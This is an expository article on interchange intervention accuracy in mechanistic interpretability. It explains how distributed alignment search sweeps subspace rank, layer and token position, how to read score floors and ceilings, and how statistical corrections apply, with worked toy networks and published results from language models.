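# Interchange intervention accuracy across subspace rank, layer and token position

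## Swapping part of a network's state and scoring the result

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers use it to test claims that a network computes a particular intermediate quantity on the way to its answer and stores it in a particular part of its internal state. They run the network on one input, overwrite that part of its state with the corresponding part from a run on a different input, let the computation finish, and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts. IIA is the share of trials in which it does. The score depends on how much of the state they overwrite and at what point in the network, so they usually report a table or a family of curves.

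### States, layers and token positions

Most of the networks in this work are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for each one. Llama-2-7B, a language model that turns up often in these experiments, has $d = 4096$ and 32 layers. The layers run in order, and each of them updates every token's vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

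$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attn is attention, which moves information from one token's vector to another's. MLP is a small nonlinear network that works on each token's vector separately. Both add to the vector rather than replace it, so at any depth the state is the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back through another.

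Information moves between tokens only through attention, so editing one token's vector after layer $\ell$ does not change copies of the same information that earlier layers have already moved to other tokens.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If the whole space were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match, the network would behave the same. Nothing in the architecture therefore favours storing a quantity in a single coordinate over storing it along a direction that combines thousands of them.

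### A variable, two inputs and a prediction

The claim under test is written as a small causal model, which has a few variables and a rule for computing each one from others. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses two-digit addition as one of its cases. In the school method for 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The carry is a high-level variable, and the hypothesis is that a language model computes it too.

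In a second sum, 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If we run the school method on 17 + 25 but set the carry to its value in 30 + 47, the answer is 32. Here 17 + 25 is the base input, 30 + 47 is the source input, and 32 is the counterfactual label. An interchange intervention makes the corresponding change in the network. While the network processes 17 + 25, the experimenter replaces the value of the part of its state that supposedly holds the carry with the value that part had during 30 + 47. An output of 32 is fairly specific evidence for the hypothesis, because 32 is not the correct answer to either sum. An edit that did nothing would leave the output at 42, and one that copied the source's whole answer would give 77.

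Replacement values could also be random noise or zeros. In *RAVEL*, a benchmark about facts such as a city's country and language, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that most conceivable edits set a state to values that no input produces. An interchange intervention at least uses a value that the swapped part takes on some input, but the combination of the new part and the unchanged remainder may still be a state the network never reaches without intervention.

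### Two neurons that compute a conjunction

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to do by hand. The task is to compute the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1, so the output should be true only if both are 1. The hypothesised algorithm stores the first input in a variable $V_1$ and the second in a variable $V_2$, then outputs $V_1 \wedge V_2$.

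The network has two hidden neurons. Their weights rotate the input by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20° - x_2\sin 20°, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20° + x_2\cos 20°$$

The output is $O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$, and the network answers "true" when $O > 0$. It gets all four inputs right.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $O$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
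| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Suppose neuron $h_1$ holds $V_1$, the base input is [0, 1] and the source input is [1, 1]. In the algorithm, the swap makes $V_1$ true and $V_2$ is already true, so the counterfactual label is "true". In the network, the swap changes $h_1$ from −0.34 to 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". Because this does not match the counterfactual label, an experimenter who stopped here would conclude that the network does not implement this algorithm.

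Geiger and colleagues trace the failure to the choice of coordinates. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates $y_1$ and $y_2$. This undoes the network's rotation, so $y_1$ is the first input and $y_2$ is the second. The base state is now (0, 1) and the source state is (1, 1). Swapping $y_1$ alone turns the base state into (1, 1). Rotating that state forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output is 0.08, which counts as "true", as predicted. The swap works for every pair of inputs because it produces exactly the hidden state the network would have computed from the source's first input and the base's second input, and the network is correct on every such input.

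### The swap as a formula

The same operation works in $d$ dimensions. Write $h_b$ for the state at some layer and token in the base run and $h_s$ for the corresponding state in the source run. The distributed interchange intervention replaces $h_b$ with

$$h' = h_b + P(h_s - h_b)$$

where $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto a subspace of $k$ dimensions. The number $k$ is the rank of the swap. Inside the subspace $h'$ agrees with the source, and in every direction perpendicular to it $h'$ agrees with the base.

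To see that this is "rotate, swap $k$ coordinates, rotate back", let $Q$ be a $d \times d$ rotation matrix and $S_k$ the diagonal matrix with $k$ ones followed by zeros. Rotating gives $z_b = Qh_b$ and $z_s = Qh_s$. Swapping the first $k$ coordinates gives $z' = z_b + S_k(z_s - z_b)$. Since $Q^\top$ undoes $Q$, rotating back gives

$$h' = Q^\top z' = h_b + Q^\top S_k Q\,(h_s - h_b)$$

so $P = Q^\top S_k Q$. If $R$ is the matrix made of the first $k$ rows of $Q$, this is just $P = R^\top R$. *ReFT* (2024), which adapts language models by editing their states, writes the swap in this compact form. The other $d - k$ rows of $Q$ have dropped out. Turning the rows of $R$ within the space they span does not change $P$ either, which means that a swap can pick out a subspace but cannot say which directions inside it are the meaningful ones.

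When $k = 1$, the subspace has a single unit vector $v$, and the edit is $h' = h_b + (v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b)\,v$. In the conjunction network, $v = (0.94, 0.34)$. The base state has component 0 along $v$ and the source state has component 1, so the edit adds $v$ to the base state (−0.34, 0.94). This gives (0.60, 1.28), the same result as before.

The rotation is one choice of alignment map, the invertible function that produces the coordinates to swap. Other invertible functions, including nonlinear ones, can replace it.

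### Interchange intervention accuracy

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a set of pairs of base and source inputs, $N$ the network, $A$ the algorithm and $V$ the variable. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{h \leftarrow h'}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the network's output after the swap matches the counterfactual label, and 0 otherwise. Geiger and colleagues average over every combination of inputs. A language model has too many inputs for that, so later work such as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), on how Llama handles cyclic concepts, computes IIA over a fixed dataset of input pairs. An IIA of 100% over all combinations means that the algorithm describes the network perfectly under the chosen alignment, as far as these interventions can test.

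The conjunction network has only sixteen pairs, so we can check them all. Swapping the rotated coordinate $y_1$ gives the right answer on all sixteen. Swapping the neuron $h_1$, which is the wrong thing to swap, gives the right answer on fifteen, or 94%, and fails only on the pair worked through above. Swapping nothing gives the right answer on twelve, because on those pairs the counterfactual label matches the network's original output. Only the other four pairs test the hypothesis, and swapping $h_1$ gives the right answer on three of them.

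So an IIA means little unless we know the composition of $\mathcal{D}$. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling of source inputs can leave out the settings that matter. They also drop every pair in which the network gets the base or the source input wrong before the swap, because an error after the swap would then give no information about the variable. Their scores therefore describe the network only on inputs it already gets right.

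In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues average two scores, Cause and Iso (for isolation). Cause measures whether a swap changes the intended attribute. If the swapped subspace encodes a city's continent, putting Tokyo's value into a run on "Paris is in the continent of" should produce "Asia". Iso measures whether the swap leaves other attributes unchanged, so the same swap in a run on "People in Paris speak" should still produce "French". A swap that replaced all of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's would score well on Cause but badly on Iso.

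### How distributed alignment search finds the subspace

We can see the right rotation from the weights in the conjunction network, but not in a language model. Before 2023, researchers mostly searched by brute force through groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace by gradient descent.

The experimenter first fixes the site, meaning the layer and token position, and the rank $k$. The algorithm supplies a counterfactual label $y^*$ for every pair in a training set. $R$ starts as $k$ random orthonormal vectors. For each pair, the network runs on both inputs, the swap replaces $h_b$ with $h'$, and the base run continues through the remaining layers to a probability for each possible output. The loss is the cross-entropy against the counterfactual label:

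$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_N\big(y^* \mid b,\; h \leftarrow h_b + R^\top R\,(h_s - h_b)\big)$$

Training uses cross-entropy as the loss instead of IIA because IIA is a count and has no useful gradient. The gradient of the loss flows back through the later layers to $R$. Training updates only $R$, under a parameterisation that keeps its rows orthonormal, and the network's own weights stay frozen.

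Geiger and colleagues learned the full matrix $Q$, which for Llama-2-7B would be 4096 × 4096, or about 16.8 million numbers. To avoid learning that many, Huang and colleagues learn only the $k$ vectors needed for the swap. The site and the rank are discrete choices, so gradient descent cannot adjust them, although some later variants do learn the rank.

DAS searches for a subspace that produces the predicted outputs, and the experimenter then scores that subspace on the same criterion. A low score after a competent search is informative about that site and rank, but a high score needs more careful interpretation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for having found a feature the network really computes with.

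### Reading a variable off a state

Probing is an older way to look for a variable and takes less computation. A researcher collects states $h$, labels each with the value of the variable, and trains a classifier to predict the label, in the simplest case $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ with $g$ a softmax. The probe does not alter the network's run. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the state, but as Barez and colleagues note, a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. For example, suppose the conjunction network had a third neuron that copies $x_1$ and has an outgoing weight of zero. A probe could recover $x_1$ perfectly from that neuron, but swapping the neuron's value would not change the output.

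This happens in trained networks too. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as its tokens, to count the objects in simple pictures. In the last layers, a linear probe recovers the count from the patches that contain objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' states doesn't change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe does poorly on the same patches, but moving one object's state from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changes the prediction from 1 to 2. They suggest that attention still reads from the patches in the middle layers and has stopped by the end. They call this explanation preliminary, but the mismatch itself is clear in their results, which come from one model and 20 pairs of images.

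Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared probes with DAS on the same states. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "(name) was born in 19", so that the next digit is the decade of birth. At layer 8, on the last token of the name, they replaced the state's component along a single direction with the component from another person's prompt, the source, and measured how far the predicted decade then was from the source person's. The direction came from an ordinary least-squares probe, a ridge probe (least squares with a penalty on large weights, its strength chosen for the best result after the swap) or DAS.

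| Direction | Squared error when reading off the birth year | Squared error in decades after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Ranking the directions by the effect of swapping them exactly reverses their ranking by how well they predict the birth year. Swapping the best predictor has no effect, since its error of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. This happens because least squares sets the weight along each principal direction of the states to the covariance with the target divided by the variance, so directions in which the states barely vary get enormous weights from tiny chance correlations. Some of the probe's excellent fit is surely noise of this kind, as Emneby and colleagues fitted 4,096 weights to 8,000 prompts and held none out for testing. Swapping the DAS direction at this one site moves the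 answer only part of the way, since an error of 6.4 still means a typical miss of two and a half decades.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap when features are deleted rather than swapped, as they were in the other experiments. It splits the states into many features and ranks them twice, by their weight in a probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Deleting features that rank high on both lists flips the output much more often than deleting the same number that rank high only for probe weight.

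### Rank, layer and token position

Rank, layer and token position fully specify a swap. A sweep varies these, trains a separate subspace for each combination and records the IIA.

Rank runs from 0, where nothing changes, to $d$, where the source's state replaces the base's entirely. In the conjunction network $d = 2$, so the rank can only be 0, 1 or 2. The score is twelve out of sixteen at rank 0 and sixteen at rank 1 with the right direction. At rank 2 the network gives the source's answer, and the score drops back to twelve.

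The layer determines how much of the computation has happened before the swap. A variable the network has not yet computed cannot be swapped. In later layers, the variable may still be in the state, but swapping it has no effect if the remaining computation no longer uses it, as with the patches in the last layers of the counting network.

Token position is harder to define than layer or rank, because prompts differ in length and the fifth token of one has no natural counterpart in another. Researchers therefore usually define positions by their role, such as the last token of a city's name or the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They also tend to test few positions. Huang and colleagues searched all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B but only the last token of the entity's name, and Mueller and colleagues tried a few hand-picked positions at each layer.

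## How a sweep is run and what its end points mean

Directions that carry a variable at one layer may not carry it at the next, so each cell of a sweep (one site at one rank) needs its own search. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) ran a sweep on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers and $d = 2304$. The model answered questions such as "A banana is yellow. What color is a banana?" by giving the letter of one of four options. Their hypothesised algorithm has two high-level variables. The answer pointer is the position of the correct option in the list, and the answer token is the letter printed at that position. For each variable, they trained subspaces at all 26 layers and at ten ranks from 16 to 1152, always at the last token of the prompt. This required 520 searches for each of five random seeds.

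### Training, choosing and testing

The procedure needs separate training, validation and test pairs. Chang and colleagues trained each subspace on 200 pairs, chose the best layer and rank on another 200 per variable, and measured the final IIA on a further 200 per variable. No base question appears in more than one set. IIA tends to be too high on the training pairs, because gradient descent fitted the subspace to them, and on the validation pairs, because the experimenter chose the cell that scored best on them. To draw a whole curve instead of reporting one best cell, the experimenter scores every cell on the test pairs but still makes all choices, such as which seed to keep, on the validation pairs.

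Seeds matter because gradient descent can stop at a poor subspace if it starts in a bad place. Geiger and colleagues trained each cell three times and kept the best run. They reported IIA on the training pairs, which was fairly harmless because they had between 10,000 and 640,000 of them. With 200 pairs it would be a serious problem, since a rank-512 subspace of Gemma's state has over a million trainable parameters.

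*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies the same steps to the carry in four-digit addition. It screens four layers and two token positions, compares three seeds on 256 tuning pairs, and freezes the best subspace before scoring it on 64 new pairs. The chosen subspaces have over 2,000 dimensions, about half of the state, but swapping them rarely works. IIA is 9.4% on the tuning pairs and 12.5% on the new ones for one checkpoint of the model, and 3.1% and 1.6% for another.

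Chang and colleagues took about eight and a half hours per seed to run all 520 searches. Their method, PLOT, first swaps whole states and uses optimal transport (a way of matching two collections with the least total mismatch) to compare the resulting output changes with those the algorithm predicts. It then searches in detail only inside the most promising layer. When PLOT chose the layer and DAS learned the subspace there, the search took 25 minutes and reached an average IIA of 87.5%, compared with 89.6% for the full sweep.

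### Both ends of the curve for "L equals R"

Whether 87.5% is a good score depends on the scores from swapping nothing and from swapping everything. We can work out both for a small task. A network receives two bits, L and R, which are independent fair coin flips, and always answers correctly whether they are equal. We want to know whether some site holds L in a subspace of its own.

Write $L_b, R_b$ for the bits in the base input and $L_s, R_s$ for those in the source input. The counterfactual label takes L from the source and R from the base, so it is "equal" when $L_s = R_b$. With no swap, the network reports whether $L_b = R_b$. This agrees with the counterfactual label exactly when the two inputs have the same L:

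$$\mathrm{IIA}(k=0) = P(L_b = L_s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At full rank, if the site carries everything that later layers use about both bits, the network reports whether $L_s = R_s$. That agrees with the counterfactual label exactly when the two inputs have the same R:

$$\mathrm{IIA}(k=d) = P(R_b = R_s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Patching the whole state moves L correctly but also replaces R, so the hypothesis can succeed only between the two ends of the sweep. Each row below covers a quarter of all pairs.

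| Bits that differ between base and source | No swap | Swap L only | Swap R only | Swap whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | right | right | right | right |
| L only | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| R only | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Both | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| **IIA** | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A score of 50% could mean that the swap had no effect, replaced too much, replaced the wrong bit, or scrambled the output at random. These cases have the same average but different patterns of accuracy across the kinds of pair, so it helps to report IIA for each kind.

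The same thing happens in language models. Mueller and colleagues include a version of the RAVEL task in which half of the base prompts ask about the tested attribute, such as a city's continent, and half ask about another attribute. Swapping the city's whole state replaces all of its attributes, so it should give the right answer on roughly half of the prompts, those that ask about the tested attribute. In their results, whole-state swapping averages between 45% and 53% across layers for two models and three attributes, while DAS averages between 57% and 75%. Some of those layers may score near 50% because the swap has no effect there, and the averages do not show which.

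The score at full rank can be close to zero. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) studies a network that reads a list of numbers and reports the largest so far. Suppose the largest so far is 40, the next number is 30, and the experimenter swaps in the state for 55. Swapping the whole vector should make the network output 55. Swapping only the direction that encodes size should make it output 30, because it treats the new number as the largest but still identifies it as 30. If we score the whole-vector swap against the prediction for the size direction, it gets 0% even when it works perfectly, because the network outputs 55 and the prediction is 30.

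### Why accuracy need not rise with rank

A larger subspace can't necessarily do everything a smaller one can, because a swap of rank $k$ has to replace all $k$ dimensions rather than at most $k$.

Suppose that in the "L equals R" network one direction carries L, a perpendicular direction carries R, and later layers ignore the other $d - 2$. The best achievable IIA is 50% at rank 0, 100% at every rank from 1 to $d - 1$, and 50% at rank $d$. The plateau at 100% exists because the extra dimensions can cover directions that later layers ignore. If R instead takes up $r$ dimensions, and replacing any of them spoils it, the plateau ends at rank $d - r$. In general, the best achievable IIA cannot fall from one rank to the next if later layers ignore some direction outside the best subspace at the lower rank.

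A measured curve can also dip because gradient descent failed to find a good subspace. In one row of results from Geiger and colleagues, for layer 11 of a fine-tuned BERT model, IIA is 0.91, 0.92 and 0.86 at ranks 64, 128 and 256. These ranks are per variable, and some swaps move two variables at once, so the largest swaps replace 512 of the 768 dimensions. IIA may drop at rank 256 because such large swaps disturb something the network depends on, or because gradient descent found a worse subspace. More seeds at rank 256 would help distinguish these explanations.

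### When whole-state patching is a ceiling

Researchers often treat the whole-state score as the most that any subspace at the site could achieve. This is fair when the counterfactual label is always the source's own answer. The answer token in the multiple-choice task is an example, because patching the source's letter into the base run should make the model output that letter. At the best layer of Gemma-2-2B, Mueller and colleagues get 100% with whole-state patching and 97% with DAS. Patching the whole state at this site evidently transfers the variable, and the three-point gap comes from the subspace that DAS found.

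The answer pointer represents the position of the correct option, not its letter. If the base options are A to D, the source options are H, T, P and X, and the source's third option is correct, the counterfactual label is C. A late whole-state swap copies the source's letter and gives P instead. The best whole-state score for this variable is 77%, but DAS reaches 93%, so the whole-state score is not a ceiling.

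Choosing pairs that differ only in the variable makes the whole-state score more useful. In "L equals R" this means keeping R the same, and whole-state patching then scores 100%. However, such pairs no longer test whether the subspace leaves R unchanged. Even with these pairs, the whole-state score is not a strict upper bound. Suppose the answer changes when some internal sum rises by at least 2, and the source differs from the base along two perpendicular directions, one adding 3 to the sum and the other subtracting 2. Patching the whole state adds only 1, so the answer stays the same, while patching only the direction that adds 3 changes it.

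*The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) narrows its sweep by using whole-state patching to choose a token position, the full stop at the end of a sentence. It then runs DAS there at the layer with the best IIA. This screening saves a lot of computation and is reasonable when the full swap is supposed to flip the answer. In "L equals R" with independent bits, it would miss a site that holds both L and R, because such a site scores 50%, the same as a site that holds neither.

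### How the choice of pairs sets the floor

As in the conjunction network, the score with no swap is the share of pairs whose counterfactual label equals the network's original answer. The experimenter controls this share by choosing how often L is true. If L is true with probability $q$ instead of one half, the score with no swap becomes $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 82% at $q = 0.9$. Whole-state patching stays at 50% if R is still a fair coin.

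Chang and colleagues separate pairs that change the variable from pairs that leave it fixed. They point out that a method that has learned nothing scores perfectly on the fixed pairs, and that earlier work mixed the two types in ways that make the average hard to interpret. For the multiple-choice task they use only pairs that change the variable, so the floor is zero. Consistent with this, swapping the entire last-token state at layer 6 gives an IIA of 0% for the answer pointer with all five seeds.

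An intervention that does nothing would also score zero on the carry, because the carry differs in every pair and the score counts only the exact counterfactual answer. The 12.5% is therefore a small success, whereas 50% on "L equals R" is no better than doing nothing. On Mueller and colleagues' addition data, doing nothing should score about 25%. Half of their source inputs are random and leave the carry unchanged about half the time, and the other half always require a different answer.

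A task with only two possible answers needs both pairs that change the variable and pairs that leave it fixed. A swap that always flips the answer, whatever the source contains, would get 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second.

### Errors on unaltered inputs

A perfect swap of L puts the network in the state it would have had on a third input that has the source's L and the base's R. If the network gets that input wrong, the trial counts as a failure. The IIA of a perfect swap is therefore about equal to the network's ordinary accuracy. Gemma-2-2B answers 65% of Mueller and colleagues' two-digit additions correctly, so without filtering, 65% could be the highest achievable IIA for the carry.

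With two equally likely answers, the network's errors lower the top of the range but not the bottom. In "L equals R", a network with accuracy $a$ scores $\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ without an intervention, so a network with 80% accuracy has a usable range of 50% to 80%. Chang and colleagues, like Mueller and colleagues, filter out errors on the base and source inputs, but the network may still get the third input wrong.

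Scores also depend on the rule for counting an output as correct. Mueller and colleagues accept a generated continuation if it contains the expected letter after a space, even when other text surrounds it. Chang and colleagues found this too lenient and require the most likely next token to be the letter itself. Scores from the two groups are therefore not strictly comparable, even on the same task.

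### Joining several token positions

If a variable might be spread over several tokens, the experimenter can concatenate their vectors and look for a subspace of the result, which has $p \cdot d$ dimensions for $p$ positions. For five tokens of Llama-2-7B this is 20,480 dimensions, so a rank-64 subspace covers 0.3% of them, compared with 1.6% for a single token.

Rank means something different when a swap covers several token positions. Applying a separate rank-$k$ swap at each of $p$ positions amounts to a swap of rank $p \cdot k$ in the joined space. But if all the positions hold copies of the same bit and the copies always change together, swapping one direction in the joined space can replace them all. Curves for one token and for five tokens can each be read separately, but comparing them at equal rank is misleading.

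The joined space is also much harder to search. Geiger and colleagues looked at only one token in BERT because a rotation across all tokens would have been too large. BERT reads up to 512 tokens with $d = 768$, so the full rotation matrix would have about 155 billion entries. Learning only the $k$ directions needed for the swap reduces this to $k \cdot p \cdot d$ numbers for $p$ tokens, which is manageable but still $p$ times as many as for a single token. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem for phrases of several tokens by pooling their vectors into one, but this loses any information about which token held what.

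The full-rank end point also changes. Replacing every position at a layer makes the rest of the computation identical to the source run, so the network must give the source's answer and the score is known without an experiment. The experimenter has to measure the score when replacing only a single position.

### The best of 560 cells

Take a sweep over 28 layers, 4 token positions and 5 ranks, which has 560 cells. Score each cell on 100 test pairs, and suppose that no swap works, so that the true accuracy is 50% everywhere. The number of correct pairs in a cell has mean 50 and standard deviation $\sqrt{100 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}} = 5$. A given cell gets 65 or more right with probability 0.00176. If the cells are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

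$$1 - (1 - 0.00176)^{560} \approx 0.63$$

On average, the best cell scores about three standard deviations above the mean, at roughly 65%, which would look like a modest discovery at one particular layer. The same cell's expected score on 100 fresh pairs is 50%.

If all 560 cells in a sweep were independent and had a true accuracy of 50%, the best measured accuracy would average about 65% with 100 test pairs per cell and about 55% with 1,000. Real cells are not independent, since neighbouring layers and ranks tend to succeed and fail on the same pairs. If the 560 cells behaved like 20 independent ones, the best would average about 59% with 100 pairs per cell.

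Reporting a maximum is common. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* summarises each token position by its highest score over all layers, on 100 held-out pairs. The score is a change in odds rather than IIA, but taking the maximum inflates any noisy score. Mueller and colleagues keep the best token position at each layer and then report the best layer, alongside the average over layers. Their benchmark also has a private test set that submitters cannot see, which limits how far anyone can tune to it.

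### Confidence intervals for IIA

Most papers report IIA as a single number. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes treating it as an estimate of a population average, over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If the experimenter fixes the number of pairs $n$ in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the measured IIA is within

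$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 100 pairs and 95% confidence, the margin is almost 14 percentage points. Getting it down to 5 points takes 738 pairs. Exact binomial intervals are usually narrower. For the carry, 8 successes in 64 pairs give an interval of about 6% to 23%.

These margins assume that nobody looks at the results early. If an experimenter checks after every pair and stops when the score looks good, the interval must hold at all sample sizes at once. Asiaee's simplest method divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all values of $n$, which widens the margin at 100 pairs to 26 points.

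Selecting the best cell requires a similar correction. Asiaee's simplest suggestion is to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates. For 560 cells with 100 pairs each, the Hoeffding margin becomes 22 points, so the interval for the lucky cell at 65% includes 50%. With exact binomial probabilities, a cell must score at least 70% to rule out luck at the 5% level. Alternatives include dropping clearly inferior candidates early and controlling the expected share of false discoveries. An experimenter who picks one cell on validation pairs and tests only that cell on new pairs needs no correction.

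Asiaee also uses a tighter interval based on betting. For each possible value $m$ of the true IIA, a hypothetical gambler bets on whether each new result will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. The method rejects $m$ if the money grows that much. This works especially well when nearly all trials succeed. For a simplified version of a handwritten-digit classifier with an IIA of 99%, the betting method needed 64 trials to establish that IIA was at least 90%, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,141.

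To compare two candidates, such as neighbouring ranks on a curve, Asiaee recommends scoring both on the same pairs and computing a confidence interval for the difference. In one comparison between two simplified classifiers, the difference was 3.3 points. The margin was 6.7 points with the Hoeffding method and 1.6 with the betting method, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

Asiaee tested these tools on digit classifiers and on circuits in GPT-2 Small, but has not yet applied them to a DAS sweep. They make IIA measurements more reliable, but they do not address whether the hypothesised algorithm matches the network's causal structure. Researchers still need to say which swaps the score covers. The simplified classifier's 99% IIA was measured with each of its 256 hidden units having a 10% chance of being swapped. When that chance was 50%, its IIA was 69%.

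## Equality and entailment: the first tables of rank by layer

Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS with two sweeps, one on a small network that compares objects and one on the language model BERT. In both, swapping a linear subspace at one layer gives an IIA of 100%, and the scores at the other layers suggest how the network gets from input to answer.

### A comparison of two comparisons

The first task, hierarchical equality, comes from developmental and cognitive psychology, where it is used to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects $w, x, y, z$, and the answer is "true" if $(w = x) = (y = z)$, meaning that either both pairs match or neither does. This is the "L equals R" task again, except that the network must now compute L and R from the objects.

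*Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) uses a network for this task with the two relations built into its design. One pretrained equality module processes the first pair, then the second pair, then the two results. Geiger and colleagues instead trained an ordinary three-layer network that receives all four objects at once, so nothing in its design forces it to compute $w = x$ as a separate step. Each object is a random vector of four numbers, and each layer has 16 neurons. The trained network was correct on every test example, all of which used objects that were not in the training data.

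The equality experiment tested three algorithms. The first computes both relations, $w = x$ and $y = z$, and then compares them. The second computes only $w = x$ and leaves the rest to the final step. The third stores only the first object, $w$, and does all the comparisons at the end. All three always give the correct answer, so only interventions can distinguish them. Suppose the base input is (B, B, C, D), for which the answer is "false", and the source input is (A, A, E, F). Copying the relation $w = x$ from the source gives the counterfactual label "false", because the first pair matches in both inputs. Copying the first object turns the base into (A, B, C, D), where neither pair matches, so the counterfactual label is "true".

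The scores for the 16-neuron network are as follows, with rank counted per variable:

| Hypothesis | Rank | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Both relations | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Both relations | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left relation | 1 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Left relation | 2 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Left relation | 8 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
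| First object | 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| First object | 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| First object | 8 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The two answers are equally common in the data, so a swap that doesn't work should score about 0.5. By that standard, the two relations are represented in layer 1, the first object has no linear subspace of its own in any layer, and almost no swaps work in layer 3. Results are similar in a network with 32 neurons per layer, where both relations score 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99 in layer 1 at ranks 2, 4 and 16, between 0.63 and 0.67 in layer 2, and about 0.5 in layer 3.

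At rank 8, the subspaces for the two relations together fill all 16 dimensions of the layer. The perfect score therefore means that layer 1 splits cleanly into two halves, one for each relation. The table stops at rank 8, but at rank 16 swapping the left relation would replace the whole state, and the score would drop back to about 50%.

The score of 0.90 for the left relation at rank 8 is too low. The test of both relations includes swaps of the left relation alone, and practically all of these work in the rank-8 subspace found for that test. If the two rows come from the same trained network, the search for the left relation could have found that subspace too, but gradient descent settled on one that scores about ten points lower. Any network that computes both relations also computes the left one, so the left relation is not really a rival hypothesis.

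### Why one direction is nearly enough

Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, sets the weights of a small network for the same task by hand, which makes it possible to follow a swap through the layers. Here each object has two numbers and the first layer has eight neurons:

$$\max(w - x, 0),\quad \max(x - w, 0),\quad \max(y - z, 0),\quad \max(z - y, 0)$$

Each of these terms takes up two neurons. The first four neurons are all zero exactly when $w = x$, and their sum, $D_{wx}$, is the total difference between $w$ and $x$. Geiger swapped those four neurons, the other four, and both groups at once, and all 2,048 swaps gave the right answer.

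Swapping only the direction that sums the first four neurons would also transfer the relation, because the second layer uses those neurons only through their sum. Accuracy for this network would therefore be 100% from rank 1 up to rank 4, the rank at which the two relations fill the layer. The trained network reaches 88% with one direction per relation and 97% with two. Its later layers probably use one direction for most of each relation and a few others for the rest, although an imperfect search could also explain the gap at rank 1.

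### How the relations merge into the answer

The second layer of the hand-built network holds $D_{wx}$, $D_{yz}$, and the positive parts of $D_{wx} - D_{yz}$ and $D_{yz} - D_{wx}$. From these, the network computes

$$|D_{wx} - D_{yz}| - 0.999999\,(D_{wx} + D_{yz})$$

and answers "false" if the result is positive, which happens when exactly one of the two differences is zero.

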